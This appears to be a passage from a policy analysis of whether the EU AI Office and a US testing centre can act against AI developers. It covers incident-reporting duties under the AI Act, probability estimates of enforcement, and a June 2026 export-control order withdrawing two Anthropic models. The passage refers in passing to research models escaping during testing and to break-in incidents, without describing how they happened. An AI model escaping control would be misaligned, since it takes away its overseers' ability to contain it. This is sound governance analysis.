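It is also unclear which incidents a developer has to report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. If the RubyGems incident did, OpenAI broke no rule by not reporting it, and the Office had no breach to punish.

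These are possible faults in the mandate, which means the set of cases the law allows a body to handle. A fault in the body is different, because it would prevent the Office from acting even where the law clearly allowed it to. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the courts would accept the Act's reach over an escape during testing. The chance that the Office would compel a resisting developer in such a case is then:

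chance that the Act applies × chance that the Office performs if it does  
0.60 × 0.14 ≈ 8%

The 8% is the relevant figure for someone who wants protection from escaped research models. Anyone deciding whether to give the Office more responsibility should use the 14%, because a court ruling against the Commission would not be evidence of how brave or skilled the Office's staff are. Only the EU's legislators can change Article 2, which would raise the 60%. Hiring more evaluators or appointing a bolder head would raise the 14% but would not reduce the legal doubt.

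An unclear mandate can also hide a body's weakness, because officials who do not want to confront a company can always ask for another legal opinion. How the Office handles legal doubt is therefore evidence of how strong it is. A strong body would decide within weeks how it reads the law, publish its reasons, and let a company challenge them in court. It might also decide that the Act did not apply, in which case it would close the case, pass the evidence to an authority whose law did apply, and tell legislators about the gap. An Office that has stated no position after four months has failed to decide.

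### The American order against Anthropic

The United States acted much faster, using export controls rather than its testing centre. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored both on 1 July. These dates come from Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. According to the TechTimes article, the suspension was worldwide, so European customers also lost the models without any decision by the EU AI Office.

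The testing centre, part of the same department, has only voluntary agreements with developers and cannot withdraw a model. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and Congress did not design them for judging whether a model is safe. An observer who had studied only the centre's agreements and test rounds would have wrongly concluded that the American government could not stop a model.

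The order is therefore evidence about the government. Whether it is also evidence about the centre depends on what the centre contributed. If the centre's evaluators found the problem and the department acted because of their findings, the centre noticed and assessed the danger, and someone else completed the remaining steps. This arrangement can work well. If officials issued the order without consulting the evaluators, the likelihood ratio for the centre is close to 1, however forceful the order was. The centre's working papers from before 12 June would show which happened.

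Even for the government, it is unclear whether the order was a success. It shows that officials could decide and act against a leading company, but its speed doesn't show that the danger was real. The withdrawal ended in under three weeks. If Anthropic had fixed a fault by then, ending it was correct. If the company's customers and lobbyists had persuaded the department to give way, the government failed at the fifth step. An outsider would need the department's reasons for both decisions to know which happened.

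The EU's procedure makes this easier to judge, because the Commission would have to give reasons for a provisional ban, and a court could examine them. Having to give reasons slows the Office down, but it also protects developers from politically motivated orders. The American executive order of June 2026 on testing models before release states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the resulting system licensing in practice. Developers can't easily prepare for an unwritten rule, and auditors can't check whether officials applied it consistently.

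The order may also help or hinder the centre's future work. Developers now know that the department can withdraw a model, so they may take the centre's requests more seriously. They may also share less with its evaluators, in case a frank test result becomes the basis for the next order. If they did, models would arrive later, evaluators would get narrower access, or developers would want to keep more results confidential. The centre could publish figures on all three without revealing anything about a particular model.

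Legislators who want to rely on this arrangement should ask who would use export controls next time, on what evidence, and by what deadline. The Commerce Department could answer with a written rule that when the centre makes a specified finding, a named official must decide within, say, five days whether to restrict the model. Outsiders could then judge both offices against the same standard. Without such a rule, the centre could find a serious danger and still have to wait for officials elsewhere to decide to act.
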